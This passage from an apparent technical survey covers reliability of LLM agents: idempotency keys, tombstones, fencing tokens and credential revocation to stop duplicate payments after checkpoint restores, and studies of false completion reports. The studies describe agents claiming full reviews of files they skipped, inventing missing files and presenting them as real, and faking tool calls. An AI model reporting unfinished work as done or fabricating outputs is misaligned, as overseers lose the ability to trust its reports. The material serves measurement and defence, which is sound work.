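A key protects closed work only if the resumed work produces the same key. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), Mansoor, Phadke and Rana compute the key from the agent's identifier, the type of action, the content of the request and a rounded time. This works for a retry by the same agent a few seconds later, but much less well for the March run on the ninth, because the replacement agent may have another identifier, four days have passed, and the model may have worded the payment reference differently. Any one of these changes gives the payment a new key.

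*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key only from the fields specified in a tool's definition, so a change in wording elsewhere doesn't alter it. By default, however, the tool recognises a repeat for only 24 hours, so a run that closed on the fifth and restarted on the ninth would make the payment again.

A safer key would identify the debt rather than the attempt, for example by combining the supplier with the invoice number. The service would have to store the key for as long as anything might replay the payment. But a legitimate second instalment would look like a duplicate unless the key also included an instalment number. The billing service in Li's tests follows a convention of the payments company Stripe and rejects any request that reuses a known key with a different amount, so somebody finds out that the two attempts differ.

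### Deletion markers

Suppose the harness deletes finished tasks to save space. On the ninth, a delayed copy of the March order arrives, and the harness finds no March task and creates one. A database with several copies has the same problem. If one copy deletes an entry while another is offline, the offline copy may later send the entry back as if it were new.

Alan Demers and colleagues at Xerox described a remedy in *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (1987). The database replaces a deleted entry with a marker called a death certificate, which engineers now usually call a tombstone. When an old copy of the entry arrives, the database compares it with the marker and discards the copy. Markers take up space, so the paper proposes deleting most of them after a fixed period and keeping some longer on a few machines.

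For a task, the marker could be a short entry with the identifier, closing date and outcome. It has to outlast every message, sleeping worker and checkpoint that could restart the task. Checkpoints are the hardest case because they can be kept indefinitely. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) reports that LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, sets no default limit on how long it keeps them. The sandbox provider E2B keeps snapshots until somebody deletes them. If the harness removes its markers after 30 days and a checkpoint is restored on day 60, no marker remains to show that the task was closed. The harness can avoid this by deleting a task's checkpoints at closure, or by refusing to restore any checkpoint older than its oldest marker.

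### Fencing tokens

Fencing tokens let services refuse writes from a worker that resumes after its lease has ended. Each time the task service assigns a task, it issues a higher number, and the worker attaches that number to every write. A service that receives writes records the highest number it has received for the task and refuses any write with a lower one. Google's lock service Chubby, which Mike Burrows described in 2006, supports a version of this. A lock holder can request a description of the lock, including its generation number, and pass that description to other servers, which check whether it is still valid.

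In the invoice run, it could work like this:

| Step | Event | Highest token known to the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker A takes the task with token 7 and pauses before paying invoice 118 | 7 |
| 2 | A's lease expires and worker B takes over with token 8 | 7 |
| 3 | B pays invoice 118, and the payment service accepts token 8 | 8 |
| 4 | B closes the task, and the task service raises the token to 9 and notifies the payment service | 9 |
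| 5 | A wakes and tries to pay invoice 118 with token 7, and the payment service refuses | 9 |

The payment service would have refused A even without step 4, because A's token, 7, is lower than 8. Raising the token at closure protects against B. A delayed retry from B, or a copy of B restored from a checkpoint, would carry token 8, and a service that had not received a higher token would accept it. Raising the token only in the task record would not stop B, so the task service has to send the new token to every service that might still receive writes.

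If the payment service ignores tokens, it pays the supplier a second time at step 5, because the request is well formed and has valid credentials. The task record still shows that B completed the task. A company can't make its bank check tokens, but it can route payments through its own gateway, which checks them. This works only if the agents have no other way to reach the bank.

Tokens also don't show whether a payment is a repeat. If A sends its request just before it pauses and the request reaches the payment service before B's, the service accepts token 7, then token 8, and pays twice. A key for invoice 118 would prevent that, but a key wouldn't stop A from resuming and paying invoice 119, which B had rejected as fraudulent, because there is no earlier payment to match. A system that reassigns work therefore needs both tokens and keys.

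### Replay by a language model

Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent to an earlier state while the bank, the inbox and the ledger stay as they are. If the agent pays an invoice and crashes before it saves its progress, the restored state shows the payment as still to do. If it saves first and crashes before paying, the restored state shows the unpaid invoice as paid, which is a false completion.

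Wu and colleagues tried acting before saving and saving before acting in 96 workflows that sent payments or messages or changed other resources, and forced a failure between the two steps. Actions were repeated or missing in 90 workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the save came first. The researchers placed the failure at the worst possible moment, so these figures don't estimate how often such errors happen in practice, but they do show that neither order solves the problem.

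Conventional systems make repeated requests recognisable. A program that restarts from the same state can send a payment request with the same reference as before, and the bank matches it to the first. A language model writes its request anew. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers 500 dollars under a random reference and then crashes. After the restore, it generates a different reference, and the bank treats the transfer as a new one. In the paper's test with one model and a simulated bank, all ten restored runs paid twice, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. Setting the model to choose its most likely output each time doesn't reliably help, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

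The second run can differ from the first in more than its reference. It may split one payment into two, or email a supplier whom the first run would have telephoned. Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks in each of five agent systems, then restored a random checkpoint from each run and repeated the steps after it. In 67.7% of the 1,735 runs, the repetition differed in a way that could affect the result. The tasks were mostly technical, with several acceptable next steps, so an invoice run with a fixed procedure might vary less.

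Li reports more favourable results, but for agents that still had the first request in their conversation and could copy its key. When every service accepted keys, agents that had sent one with a slow request nearly always reused it when they repeated the request. They did so in 432 cases, with no duplicates, and invented a new key in only two others. A restore to a point before the request removes the key from the conversation, so the harness should choose the key and save it outside the checkpoint before the agent acts.

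A stricter remedy is to save the model's decisions as well. Under the rules in *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), a restarted agent may rerun earlier steps only if their effects come from the saved record. A step that had already paid invoice 118 would return the old receipt instead of paying again. The model therefore can't choose differently when a recorded step is rerun, but the step during which the agent crashed may have no record.

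Frameworks also offer different guarantees. According to Khan, CrewAI's documentation says that a restored run does not repeat completed work, while LlamaIndex's tells developers to make earlier work in a step safe to repeat. A developer who moves the invoice run from one to the other gets no warning of this difference. Khan also found in tests that frameworks did not always behave as documented.

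Zheng and colleagues propose comparing what requests mean instead of checking whether they are identical. Their design logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log, separating details that normally vary, such as references and times, from those that express intent, such as the recipient and the amount. If two requests mean the same thing, the agent receives the old result. If they differ, the system blocks the new request until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the work. Zheng and colleagues have not built or tested this design. The second model could mistakenly let a duplicate payment through or block a separate invoice from the same supplier for the same amount.

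### Ending authority and settling actions in flight

A closed task can do little damage if its agents no longer have permission to act, but permissions often last longer than the work. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, uses the term "ghost execution" for valid credentials that still authorize actions after their purpose has ended. For example, a bank may accept a payment agent's login after the March payment run is over, because the login is still valid and the bank can't tell that the run has ended.

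An expiry date limits the damage from a leftover permission, but it's better to end the permission when the task closes. A login that lasts 30 days leaves 25 days of unneeded access if the run ends on day five. Bucci and colleagues argue that a permission should end when its justification does, and that services should check it at each action. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, similarly want every delegation to carry a scope, an expiry, a link to the delegation it came from and a way to revoke it. With those links, closing the March task could also end the permissions the coordinator passed to its subagents.

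A restore can also bring back used permissions. If an agent uses a single-use approval from a manager and somebody then restores the agent to the moment just before, it holds the approval again and has no record of using it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again in both attempts, while a service that kept a list of used approvals refused every reuse. That list is a set of tombstones, and it has to be stored where the restore can't roll it back.

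Revocation can't recall a request that has already left. Bucci and colleagues point out that a revocation and a request can always cross, so a payment may go through in the same second in which the company withdraws permission for it. A safe closure would therefore take several steps:

1. Raise the fencing token, so that services refuse new writes from the old workers.
2. Cancel queued retries and scheduled wake-ups, and stop the subagents.
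3. Find out what happened to every action already sent, by looking it up or by repeating it with the same key under the new token.
4. Revoke the credentials.
5. Move the task record to a terminal state.

The order of the steps matters. If the company revokes the bank login before step 3, nobody may be able to ask the bank about an outstanding payment. If the record changes to "completed" before step 3, other agents may rely on a result that is still uncertain. Neither A2A nor ASP has a state for a task that is closing, so the record would have to show "working" in the meantime.

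Step 3 also needs a deadline. If the bank never answers, a task that waits for it before closing will be stuck in an unrecoverable active state. When the deadline passes, the coordinator could record the task as failed and pass the one uncertain payment to a named person.

### Finished execution and open responsibility

Even after all five steps, something may happen that somebody has to deal with. On the twelfth, the bank returns a March payment because the supplier's account no longer exists. The agents finished their work a week ago, but the company still owes the money.

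In *Work Agents*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) distinguish work in which responsibility ends on delivery from work in which it continues through later reviews and events. They want assignments of the second kind to specify how long responsibility lasts and what would end or renew it. In *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, Wang and Liu (2026) discuss an online shop that closes an order when payment times out, even though the customer's payment may still arrive later. An agent can quickly write the code for a new "expired" status, but somebody still has to decide what a late payment means and accept the risk of getting it wrong.

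Leaving the agent its credentials in case something comes up risks ghost execution. Ending every connection to the task is also a mistake, because the returned payment then becomes orphaned work. A company can avoid both problems by keeping someone responsible for responding while removing the agent's power to act. After closure, the accounts manager still receives news about March, but no agent can pay anything for March until somebody authorizes new work.

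### Final closure or recorded reopening

New work on a finished task can be treated as a separate task or as a continuation of the old one. A2A and ASP require a separate task, because they do not let a task leave a terminal state. This makes late messages easy to handle, since no message can legitimately change a closed task. An auditor can also still find the March report that the payment agent relied on.

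The disadvantage of opening a new task each time is that one obligation may end up with several records. If a supplier disputes an invoice three times, there are four tasks, and a person who opens only the first will see "completed". Separate tasks can also cause duplicate payments. If the idempotency key includes the task identifier, the correction gets a new key, and the service can't recognise a payment the first task already made.

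A design that allows reopening keeps the dispute, its history and its keys in one place. This suits cases people think of as continuous, such as a customer complaint or a software fault that returns. But everyone who relied on the earlier closure has to learn that it no longer holds, and the system has to distinguish a real decision to reopen from a stray message.

Khan proves that a system can't distinguish a deliberate restart of finished work from a stale message without an explicit marker. Suppose a manager restores a finished run to its approval step and changes the answer from "pay" to "reject" to start a new branch, and a network fault delivers an old answer to another finished run. The system should act on the first answer and ignore the second, but if both arrive in the same form, no rule can treat them differently. Khan therefore requires that a request to resume a completed run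 have no effect unless it declares that it starts a new branch. According to Khan, LangGraph's documentation is ambiguous about whether a request that names an earlier checkpoint is a new branch or a replay.

The record of a reopening should at least identify who decided it, why, and under what current authority. The system should issue a new fencing token and fresh credentials, so that workers from before the closure stay locked out. It must also accept each decision only once. Khan had several processes answer one paused approval at the same moment. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process performed the approved action, because each found the approval unused before any had marked it as used. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in shared storage before doing anything else, and only one claim can succeed.

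Final closure is the better default where other systems act on the result, as in the invoice run. Recorded reopening makes more sense where people need to follow a single case over months. Both designs require a new recorded decision for any new work.

### The detection signal

A simple test for work after closure is to look for any effect dated after a task closed, with no reopening event in between. If the March task closed on the fifth and a March payment left the bank on the ninth, the payment counts as work after closure unless somebody had reopened the task or opened a correction task covering it.

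The dates should come from the bank, the ledger or the mail server, because the agent may leave the second payment out of its report. The test must also allow for small differences between clocks. The closure and any reopening need to be in a log that a restore can't roll back. Otherwise, the restore that restarts the work may also delete the evidence that it had ended.

When the test finds something, the next step is to establish when the request was sent. If it was sent before closure, the task was closed with an action still in progress. If it was sent afterwards, the process logs should show whether this was unauthorized continuation or silent reactivation.

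The test misses some cases, such as a forgotten schedule that opens a new task every month, because each payment then belongs to an open task. To catch this, the investigator has to check whether each new task has a current owner who asked for it. The test also depends on being able to link each effect to a task. A bank statement shows an amount and a reference, and if the agent didn't use a fixed format for the reference, somebody may have to work out by hand which month a payment belongs to.

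## Experiments on false completion reports

A task record usually shows "completed" because an agent reported that it had finished. To measure how often such reports are false, researchers need tasks whose outcome they can establish without asking the agent. Some compare the report with the agent's tool calls, some compare it with the database the agent was meant to change, and some set tasks that nobody could complete. The share of reports found to be false ranges from almost none to almost all. The studies use different models and tasks, and they calculate their percentages with different denominators.

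### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on file reviews, where an agent can skip most of the work without causing an error. In its test suite, OverclaimBench, an agent receives a folder and writes a one-page brief on it. Three tasks involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files) and a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files). A fourth task involves 240 mathematical proofs, and a fifth involves 519 documents from a software team's backlog. The agent is asked to report how it scoped its review. All of its tools work, and the prompt puts no pressure on it to hide anything.

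Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line software, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

Before the runs, Smyth and colleagues identified the lines in each file that appear nowhere else in the folder. A file counts as touched if at least one of those lines appears in the output of a tool call by the agent or its subagents, so listing the file's name isn't enough. If any files were untouched, a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's final message and report with the list of those files and classified the agent as having admitted the gap, omitted it, or explicitly claimed a full review. The researchers call a run misleading in the last two cases.

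Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of the 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. They claimed a full review in 409 of those runs and didn't mention the gap in another 213. These 622 misleading runs are 80.4% of the incomplete reviews and 54.6% of all reviews. The lower figure is more useful to someone who receives a report and doesn't know whether the review was complete.

| Model (100 runs, except Gemini) | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
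|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
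| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 have nearly the same figure in the last column, but Fable 5 misled the user in 40 runs and Grok-4.6 in 62, because Fable 5 completed more reviews. They also misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 seldom made an outright false claim and mostly didn't mention the gap. Gemini's row isn't comparable with the others because it covers only the two text tasks.

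Some false claims were extreme. In one run, Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Other omissions were subtler. In the release check, GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had opened only 136 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the model its contents.

A file counted as touched if the run read at least one line of it, so a stricter test would find more incomplete reviews. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. One GPT-5.6-sol run read 57% of the lines in the proofs, reported that it had read all 240 files, and counted as complete.

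When the researchers had the model judge the wording from each incomplete run eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of runs. Most disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed a full review or only failed to mention the gap, and these don't affect the 80.4% figure. This consistency doesn't rule out a steady bias in the model's verdicts.

The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. All five are reviews, and the researchers developed them mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the suite harder for that model. They also made the folders large and complicated, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The 67.9% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents skip files in ordinary work.

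### What the skipped files contained

Each folder contained one to four planted defects, such as a payments function that checks the user's permission for only the first account in a batch. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of these defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by runs that touched every file.

Whether an agent reported a defect depended mostly on whether it had seen the evidence. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence had appeared in full in their tool output, and 1.8% of the rest. The false claim itself doesn't cause the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed an even larger share of the defects, 76.8%, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot. Admitting a gap is still useful, because a reader who learns that 113 proofs are unread can have somebody read them.

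A model can read an entire file and still fail to report a defect in it. In a separate trial, the researchers gave a model one defective proof and asked it to sign off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, then said it had checked the proof line by line. It may have recognised a familiar argument and reproduced it from memory instead of checking the version in the file.

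### Reviews with subagents

The researchers ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the rest. With subagents, the share of runs that touched every file rose from 43.0% to 67.5%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%.

Among the reviews that were still incomplete, however, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. It rose clearly for the Claude models and was above 90% for the GPT models with or without subagents. The total number of misleading reports still fell, from 276 in the 600 runs without subagents to 183 in the 600 with them, because far fewer reviews were incomplete.

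It is also unclear whether delegation makes an agent less likely to admit the same gap. The reviews that remain incomplete with subagents may be harder, or may have smaller gaps that are easier to overlook, and Opus 5 had only six such reviews. A coordinator may also not know what its subagents skipped. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

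### Claims contradicted by the end state

A review leaves little to check except its report, but when the task is to change a booking or issue a refund, researchers can inspect the database afterwards. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) did this for 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, in which agents from eight model families handled simulated customer-service requests. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of these (35.6%), the agent claimed in its closing message to have done the work. In 753 it admitted failure, and in 361 its message was unclear. A program classified the messages by their wording, and its labels matched human labels for 91.5% of a sample of 200.

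The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Only 6.2% of all runs were false successes, because the agents completed most tasks. The overall rate in OverclaimBench is much higher, partly because its agents often left the work incomplete.

Only 3% of failures in the telecom tasks were false successes, compared with 45% to 48% in the airline and retail tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer can also check whether the problem is fixed. This might make an agent less likely to report a repair that didn't work, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because telecom was the only domain where the customer could check, and it may differ in other ways.

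Advani also examined coding agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, where the agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it stops. Among 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success" in 75.8%. The models were older, such as GPT-4o. The figure excludes runs that stopped without an entry, as well as two agent designs that always wrote "success" when they finished. In those designs, the software around the model causes the false completions, so a better model wouldn't remove them.

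These percentages show what share of failures agents reported as successes. Someone who reads "done" needs to know what share of such claims are false, which *BABA-Bench* (2026) measured for agents that pursue a patient's case through a series of steps. Of 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had not achieved every required outcome. Of the 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work was still open.

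In tests with simulated or physical robots, failed runs do not always end in a false claim. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), 345 of 491 failed object-handling attempts ended without any claim. In *ICLWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra declared the task done in 24% of its failed robot runs and gave up in the other 76%, while Claude Opus 5.5 declared the task done in 56% of its failed runs.

### ThinkingBox

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes an end-state test for office work. In one example, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty.

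ThinkingBox prevents such a reply from counting as success in the following way:

1. Each run starts with a fresh copy of the records, so that earlier attempts can't affect it.
2. A simulated user makes a request and gives details, such as the booking reference, only if the agent asks for them.
3. The agent can change records only through the tools provided for the task.
4. Afterwards, a test compares the records with the expected result. The agent may take any route, but missing, wrong or extra changes count as failure.

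In 30 of the 507 tasks, a second model also checks the final reply, for example to see whether it states that the quiet room depends on availability.

Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on every task. GPT-5.4 did best, passing 65.4% of its runs. It passed 91.1% of the tasks at least once, but only 25.2% all 20 times. If it had the same 65.4% chance of success on every task, it would pass all 20 attempts on only about one task in 5,000. This means it was dependable on some tasks and unreliable on others, so one success on a new task would be weak evidence that it will keep succeeding. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra 58.3%.

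These failure rates don't measure false reports, because an agent that fails may say so. But Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended cleanly after valid changes to the records. A harness that treats a clean exit as success would record those tasks as completed. On average, in 79.9% of a model's failed runs, the agent didn't recover from a tool error or unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes it continued as if the action had worked. In another 10.3%, it made the wrong change, sometimes while reporting success.

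### Tasks that nobody could complete

If a task is impossible, researchers can judge a report of success without inspecting the result. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) argues that any reported success on such a task must come from an unintended shortcut. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 200 tasks that agents could not complete as instructed and tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on them. GPT-5 checked whether each agent disclosed the problem.

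| Obstacle | Runs in which the agent didn't disclose it (average of 11 models) |
|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | 62.5% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | 76.4% |
| The requested file is unreadable, but a similar one is next to it | 53.6% (answered from the similar file) |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | 72.0% |
| The file to download doesn't exist | 60.7% |

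In the two download tasks, agents often created the missing file themselves and presented it as the real one. They did this in 22.3% of runs without a download tool and 45.0% of runs where the file didn't exist. A run counted as honest if the agent or the file gave any hint that the content was invented.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) documents a weakness in using impossible tasks as tests. Agents sometimes gave correct answers even though the tools they needed were missing. The researchers checked 100 of these cases by hand, and in 91 the agent had answered without using any required tool, possibly because it had memorised the answer in training. Guo and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they score whether the agent disclosed the obstacle, so an agent that answers correctly from memory must still say that it couldn't read a file.

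SPADE-Bench, a 2026 test by Bu and colleagues, compares the plan an agent declares with the tool calls it makes. Smyth and colleagues describe the test as using simulated tools and putting the agent under pressure. A departure from the plan is weaker evidence of a false completion than a missing database entry, since an agent may change its plan for a good reason and report the change. *AgentDecept* (2026) compares agents' reports with time-ordered records of what they saw and did, and doesn't count honestly reported failures as deception. It runs each task with and without added pressure so researchers can measure the pressure's effect.

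AI companies also measure false completion. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic. Scores like these are comparable with OverclaimBench's 80.4% only if they cover similar tasks and use incomplete runs as the denominator.

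### Why agents report unfinished work as done

Smyth and colleagues suggest two possible explanations but tested neither. The first is that training rewards apparent success. During training, a grader scores the agent's attempts, and behaviour that scores well becomes more common. If the grader can't check the work, a report that claims a full review may score higher than one that admits a gap. The second is that the training tasks were so easy that agents always did what they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and false reports would appear only on harder tasks.

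Some evidence suggests that training affects whether models falsely report success. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to be less deceptive, always disclosed that a file didn't exist, but it failed to disclose a missing download tool in 72.5% of runs. The later GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. The training may have worked on some tasks without carrying over to others. To establish that, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the reward for admitting failure, then test both versions.

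Another explanation is that the agent loses track of what it has done, because a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. This limit can't explain many of the OverclaimBench results. The files for the security audit fill less than 4% of the smallest window among the proprietary models, yet in one run Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files and claimed to have read the full source. In one of Guo and colleagues' cases, the agent had found no dose for a medicine, according to the log, but then gave a specific number. Lost context could still matter in longer tasks, where the harness may have replaced the early messages with a summary.

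Agents may also report completion without checking the result. In one case from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to an online shop, and the researchers' software sent back a forged confirmation. The agent declared the task finished without looking at the order status. The confirmation gave it reason to believe the return had gone through, and only checking the order again would have corrected that belief. Four of the six text-based agents in the study declared completion in at least 99% of the runs with an injected fault, although 54% to 85% of those runs had failed.

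The clearest evidence for a cause of false reports comes from tests that changed only the instructions. Many of Guo and colleagues' tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to report a broken tool. Removing that requirement reduced undisclosed failures from 87.5% to 47.5% for one model, from 95.0% to 72.5% for another and from 87.5% to 52.5% for a third. In a separate test, telling the same three models not to guess and to report any problem reduced undisclosed failures from 64–83% to 25–50%. Instructions therefore account for part of the problem, at least in these older models, but many false reports remain unexplained.

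None of these results shows that an agent intended to mislead. Guo and colleagues use the word "deception", but their definition requires only that a report make the run look more successful than it was. *DecepEval* (2026) defines deception as goal-directed, and a false report alone can't show what goal produced it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes agents in a simulated environment that reported success after making no progress at all. Their behaviour could mean that they misjudged the situation or that they used the report as a default way to stop. Some agents in the same study made the opposite mistake. One model reached the goal in 399 runs but never reported it in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around instead.

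### Ways to catch a false report

| Method | Catches | Misses | Requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript audit | Claims about actions the agent never took | False tool responses, careless checking, actions outside the log | Complete logs and a rule for what counts as doing the work |
| End-state check | Missing, wrong and extra changes | False accounts of how the agent worked, and work that changes no records | A known correct result and a test for it |
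| Second model | Omissions and evasive wording, if it has facts to compare them with | Many confident false claims, if it has only the transcript | A model call for each run, about four seconds in Advani's tests |

The forged confirmation shows why a transcript audit isn't enough for work that changes something. The transcript contains a submitted return and a successful response, so it matches the report, but a check of the order status would find no return. An audit also needs the whole transcript, including the subagents' records, which Smyth and colleagues had to collect separately because each company's software stores them differently. Agents can also falsify the transcript. In an investigation Smyth and colleagues cite, METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

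An end-state check can't show whether an agent followed the rules in reaching a correct result. Advani cites a 2026 study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, which found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that had passed an end-state test. An end-state check also doesn't help much with a code review, because a correct database doesn't show how many files the agent read. To use the check on ordinary work, somebody also has to know the correct result in advance, or at least a property it must have.

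Using a second model to detect false successes avoids the need for a special test for each task, but it was unreliable in Advani's experiment. Advani gave five judge models the transcripts of failed and successful runs. The best judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't improve the best result, perhaps because a specification describes what should have happened but not what did. The judges also tended to rate honest failures as more suspicious than false successes. If a grader had the same tendency during training, it would reward agents for hiding their failures.

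A simple program that counts words and word pairs did better, at about 83%, and took about a millisecond per run. Advani also reports that when each method flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, the program catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. That comparison exaggerates the difference because false successes were much more common in the judge's sample (the published figures imply about 45% of runs) than in the program's (about 7%). Even a perfect judge that flagged only 10% of runs would have caught little more than a fifth of the false successes in its sample. Half of the program's alarms were false, and it needed new labelled examples for each kind of work. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

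In OverclaimBench, by contrast, the second model received a measured list of untouched files and only had to decide whether the agent's report was consistent with it. Dividing the work this way would also suit the invoice run. Software could first use the warehouse system's own delivery records to check every invoice listed as reconciled, then count the delivery checks in the transcript. If it found 340 checks for 400 invoices, a second model could read the report to see whether the coordinator had disclosed the 60 missing checks.

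## Experiments on how errors spread and whether agents recover

A false completion by the delivery agent does little harm if the coordinator catches it before the payment agent reads the report. How far such errors spread therefore depends on how often each step produces them and how often the next step catches them.

### A model of propagation

Suppose a task passes through *n* steps. Each step produces a false completion with probability *f*, and each handoff catches a false completion with probability *d*. An uncaught one then leaves any given step with probability *f*(1 − *d*). If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one passes uncaught is

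*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*(1 − *d*))<sup>*n*</sup>

With *f* = 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| Share caught at each handoff (*d*) | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 39% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 5% |

Halving the rate of false completions (*f*) has the same effect as catching half of them, because the risk depends only on the product *f*(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share caught at each handoff. If *f* is 0.1, each handoff would have to catch about 95% of false completions to keep the risk below 5% over ten steps. This value of *f* is only an example, since measured rates of false reports vary widely.

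The formula doesn't hold when the worker and the reviewer share the same context. Suppose the coordinator's summary wrongly states that all 400 invoices have a delivery record, and a reviewing agent checks the final report against that summary. The two match, so the reviewer approves the report. For this error *d* is zero, even if the reviewer catches 90% of the errors planted in a test.

Adding a second reviewer may not help if both miss the same errors, for example because they read the same misleading summary. In that case, the risk over ten steps stays at 10%. If the two reviewers each catch 90% of errors independently, together they catch 99%, and the risk falls to 1%.

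Shared context can also make the outcomes of different handoffs correlated. Suppose the summary is accurate in half of all runs, where the reviewers catch every error, and misleading in the other half, where they catch none. The average *d* is 0.5, for which the formula gives 40%. The true figure is 33%, because 65% of the runs with a misleading summary contain an uncaught error and none of the others do. Fewer runs are affected than the formula predicts, but those runs contain more uncaught errors on average.

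### After the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined whether real agents correct their errors, using 2,518 runs. These included 1,851 tasks in a computer terminal, 565 software repairs and 102 analyses of biological data. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake if it committed the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence available at that point, and led away from a solution.

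They found a first mistake in 1,122 runs:

- In 69.5% of these, the agent never recovered, meaning that it did not solve the task.
- In 72.6%, it kept acting without correcting the mistake. For example, it made new mistakes, repeated an action unchanged or declared the task done.
- In 38.5%, it never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong.

All three happened together in 13.7% of the runs.

The recovery figure is the most solid because it is based on the human labels and the outcome of the task. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the mistake was. For the science runs, the annotators also saw a model's suggestions, which may have raised their agreement.

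The other two figures depend on transcript judgments by two Google language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their agreement was 0.66 on the broad kind of mistake but only 0.30 on its exact type. Because both models come from the same company, they may also miss the same mistakes. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and detection "directional", and their draft still has a placeholder for further analysis of recovery.

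The 69.5% share of runs that never recovered also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. About three-quarters of the runs with a mistake were on terminal tasks, where agents recovered 19% of the time, compared with 72% in software repairs. With equal numbers of each, about 55% would never have recovered.

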